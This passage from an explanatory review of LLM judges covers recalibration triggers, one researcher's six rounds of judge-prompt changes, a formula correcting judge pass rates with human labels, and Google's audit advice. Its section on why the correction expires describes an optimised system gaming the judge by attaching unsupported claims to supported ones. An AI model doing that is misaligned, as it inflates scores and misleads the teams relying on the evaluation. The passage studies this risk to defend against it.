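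The original prompt was also a weak baseline, because its instructions were to score each input "relative to the others" even though the judge received one response at a time. Some of the improvement probably came from fixing that prompt.

### Frequent updates and plentiful labels

The more responsive trigger worked best in a small test with GPT on the Low–First streams. With a window of 20 turns and a threshold of 0.4, Rubric Synthesis had an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. GEPA's error was 0.49, compared with 0.59 on the schedule (another table in the paper gives 0.55).

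In both cases, the average error stayed above the threshold, so the trigger probably fired most of the times it could. That would allow up to 25 updates, compared with six on the fixed schedule. The gain may therefore have come from updating more often rather than from detecting the change. The paper does not compare the trigger with a fixed schedule that updates about as often.

Updating the judge can use a lot of tokens. In the initial tests, medium SIMBA with Gemma used about 18.7 million tokens on streams of only 500 turns. The large version used 26.3 million and did no better. Small and medium Rubric Synthesis were the only methods that performed well for the tokens they used with both judges, but the performance of scoring guides of this kind also dropped most when the cases changed.

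The biggest obstacle to using these results is getting feedback as good as the experiment's. PromptOps received the dataset's human labels immediately for every turn, which Kleinkop and colleagues call "oracle-like". They expect real feedback to be sparse, late, noisy and disputed. If one user in a hundred left a rating, collecting 20 ratings would take 2,000 answers. A thumbs-up is also poor evidence that an answer is grounded in the retrieved passages, because few users check them.

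Nobody optimised the chatbot against the judge in this experiment either, so it can't show whether recalibration keeps up with a system adapting to its judge. In the iterated training by Wolf and colleagues, which is closer to that case, the gains from fresh labels faded for most methods.

### Six rounds on one judge

Besides the loop that rewrote task prompts, Wahi ran a simpler one to improve a judge of software quality. In each of six rounds, the judge scored the same 54 directories from 1 to 5. The counts here follow from the published percentages:

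| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original scoring guide) | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limit on the score for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limit on the score for similar leaks in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
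| 6 | Reason before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The four rounds of changes to the guide brought no gain in exact matches. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the guide's wording and only reversed the order of the output, so that the written reasons came before the score. A language model writes its output in sequence, so a score that comes first can't depend on the reasons written after it. Wahi argues that in that case the model commits to a number and then justifies it.

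The change takes few resources and is worth trying, but the evidence for it is weak. The sixth round produced five more exact matches than the fifth, but only three more than the original prompt. Even if five directories improved and none got worse, a standard sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The result may also depend on which judge is used, as the gains did when Soumik tested prompt changes.

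The reference scores are another weakness. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories. A language model scored the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average. For those 39, Wahi was therefore measuring agreement with another model, which he acknowledges is the kind of arrangement his paper argues against.

One version of the judge's prompt matched 80% of the scores on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 include those 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. But the engineers appear to have scored the 15 tuning directories, so some of the drop may come from comparing the judge with the model's scores instead of theirs. The model could also have overfitted to those 15 directories.

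### Correcting the pass rate with human labels

If a team can't improve its judge, it can still estimate how far the judge's pass rate is off. It needs two figures from a sample of answers labelled by people. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of good answers that the judge passes. *Specificity*, c, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate is

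r = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers and find 120 good and 80 bad. The judge passes 108 of the good ones, so s is 0.90, and fails 56 of the bad ones, so c is 0.70. If the judge passes 66% of 10,000 answers, the corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36/0.60, or 60%.

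The margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, because s and c come from small samples. Averaging the 200 human labels directly would give a margin of about 7 points for that batch, so the correction is more useful for later batches that people haven't labelled. It still works if the share of good answers changes, as long as s and c stay the same.

*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a related method that models each judge's sensitivity and specificity using a few human-labelled datasets. With five datasets, the largest error fell to 1.2%, about half that of the best group of 14 models.

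The correction is least reliable for the weakest judges because it divides by s + c − 1, which is close to zero for a judge that is nearly guessing. The balanced accuracy of the blind judges tested by Kumar and colleagues implies a divisor of only 0.13 to 0.17, so each point of error in the pass rate becomes six to eight points in the corrected figure. For their judges with access to the source document, the correction would multiply the error by less than two.

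Small samples also limit how well a team can check a judge. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples. If a judge agrees with the human ratings on 34 of 40 examples, the 95% interval for its true agreement rate is roughly 71% to 93%. If only eight of the 40 answers are bad, the team has to estimate the judge's specificity from those eight.

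The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations of how to spend a labelling budget. When the reference is the raters' majority vote, many examples with a few raters each work best. Measuring the range of human opinion requires fewer examples with more than ten raters each.

### Why the correction expires

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on new answers as on the labelled ones. Optimisation can break that assumption. Suppose the system in the example learns to attach unsupported claims to supported ones. 60% of its answers are still good, but the judge now passes 60% of the bad ones instead of 30%. The pass rate rises from 66% to 78%, and the old correction converts that to (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 80%. The team would report a gain of 20 points even though the share of good answers had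 not changed.

New labels would show that specificity had fallen to 0.40. The formula would then give (0.78 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.18/0.30, which is the correct 60%.

An expired correction is sometimes easy to spot. If the system deleted everything the judge failed, as Crucible's filter could, the pass rate would be 100% and the old correction would return an impossible 117%. But an expired correction can also return a plausible figure, such as the 80% in the first example. A team therefore needs people to label a random sample of the current system's answers after each substantial round of optimisation. As in a blinded evaluation, the optimiser shouldn't have access to those labels.

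### Google's advice on auditing judges

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google outlined a three-part audit for LLM judges in October 2026. The first part measures how much a judge's scores vary when it scores the same output several times. Google suggests that large swings mean the scoring guide is too ambiguous. This test can reveal noise in the scores, but it can't reveal bias.

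The second part is the only one of the three that compares the judge with people. It measures the judge's agreement with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa. A judge that passes everything would score zero on kappa, however high its raw agreement.

The third part is to use several judges. Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Liao and colleagues found that judges applied a rule more leniently when it was part of a larger set, which is another reason to separate the criteria. Google also recommends running at least two different models on the same output, and suggests that teams can use the models' agreement to help spot a deteriorating evaluation without immediate human review.

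An increase in disagreement between two models is a useful warning, but continued agreement is only weak evidence that they are judging correctly. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Even judges from different model families can fail together in a loop, as they did in Zhou's arithmetic experiment.
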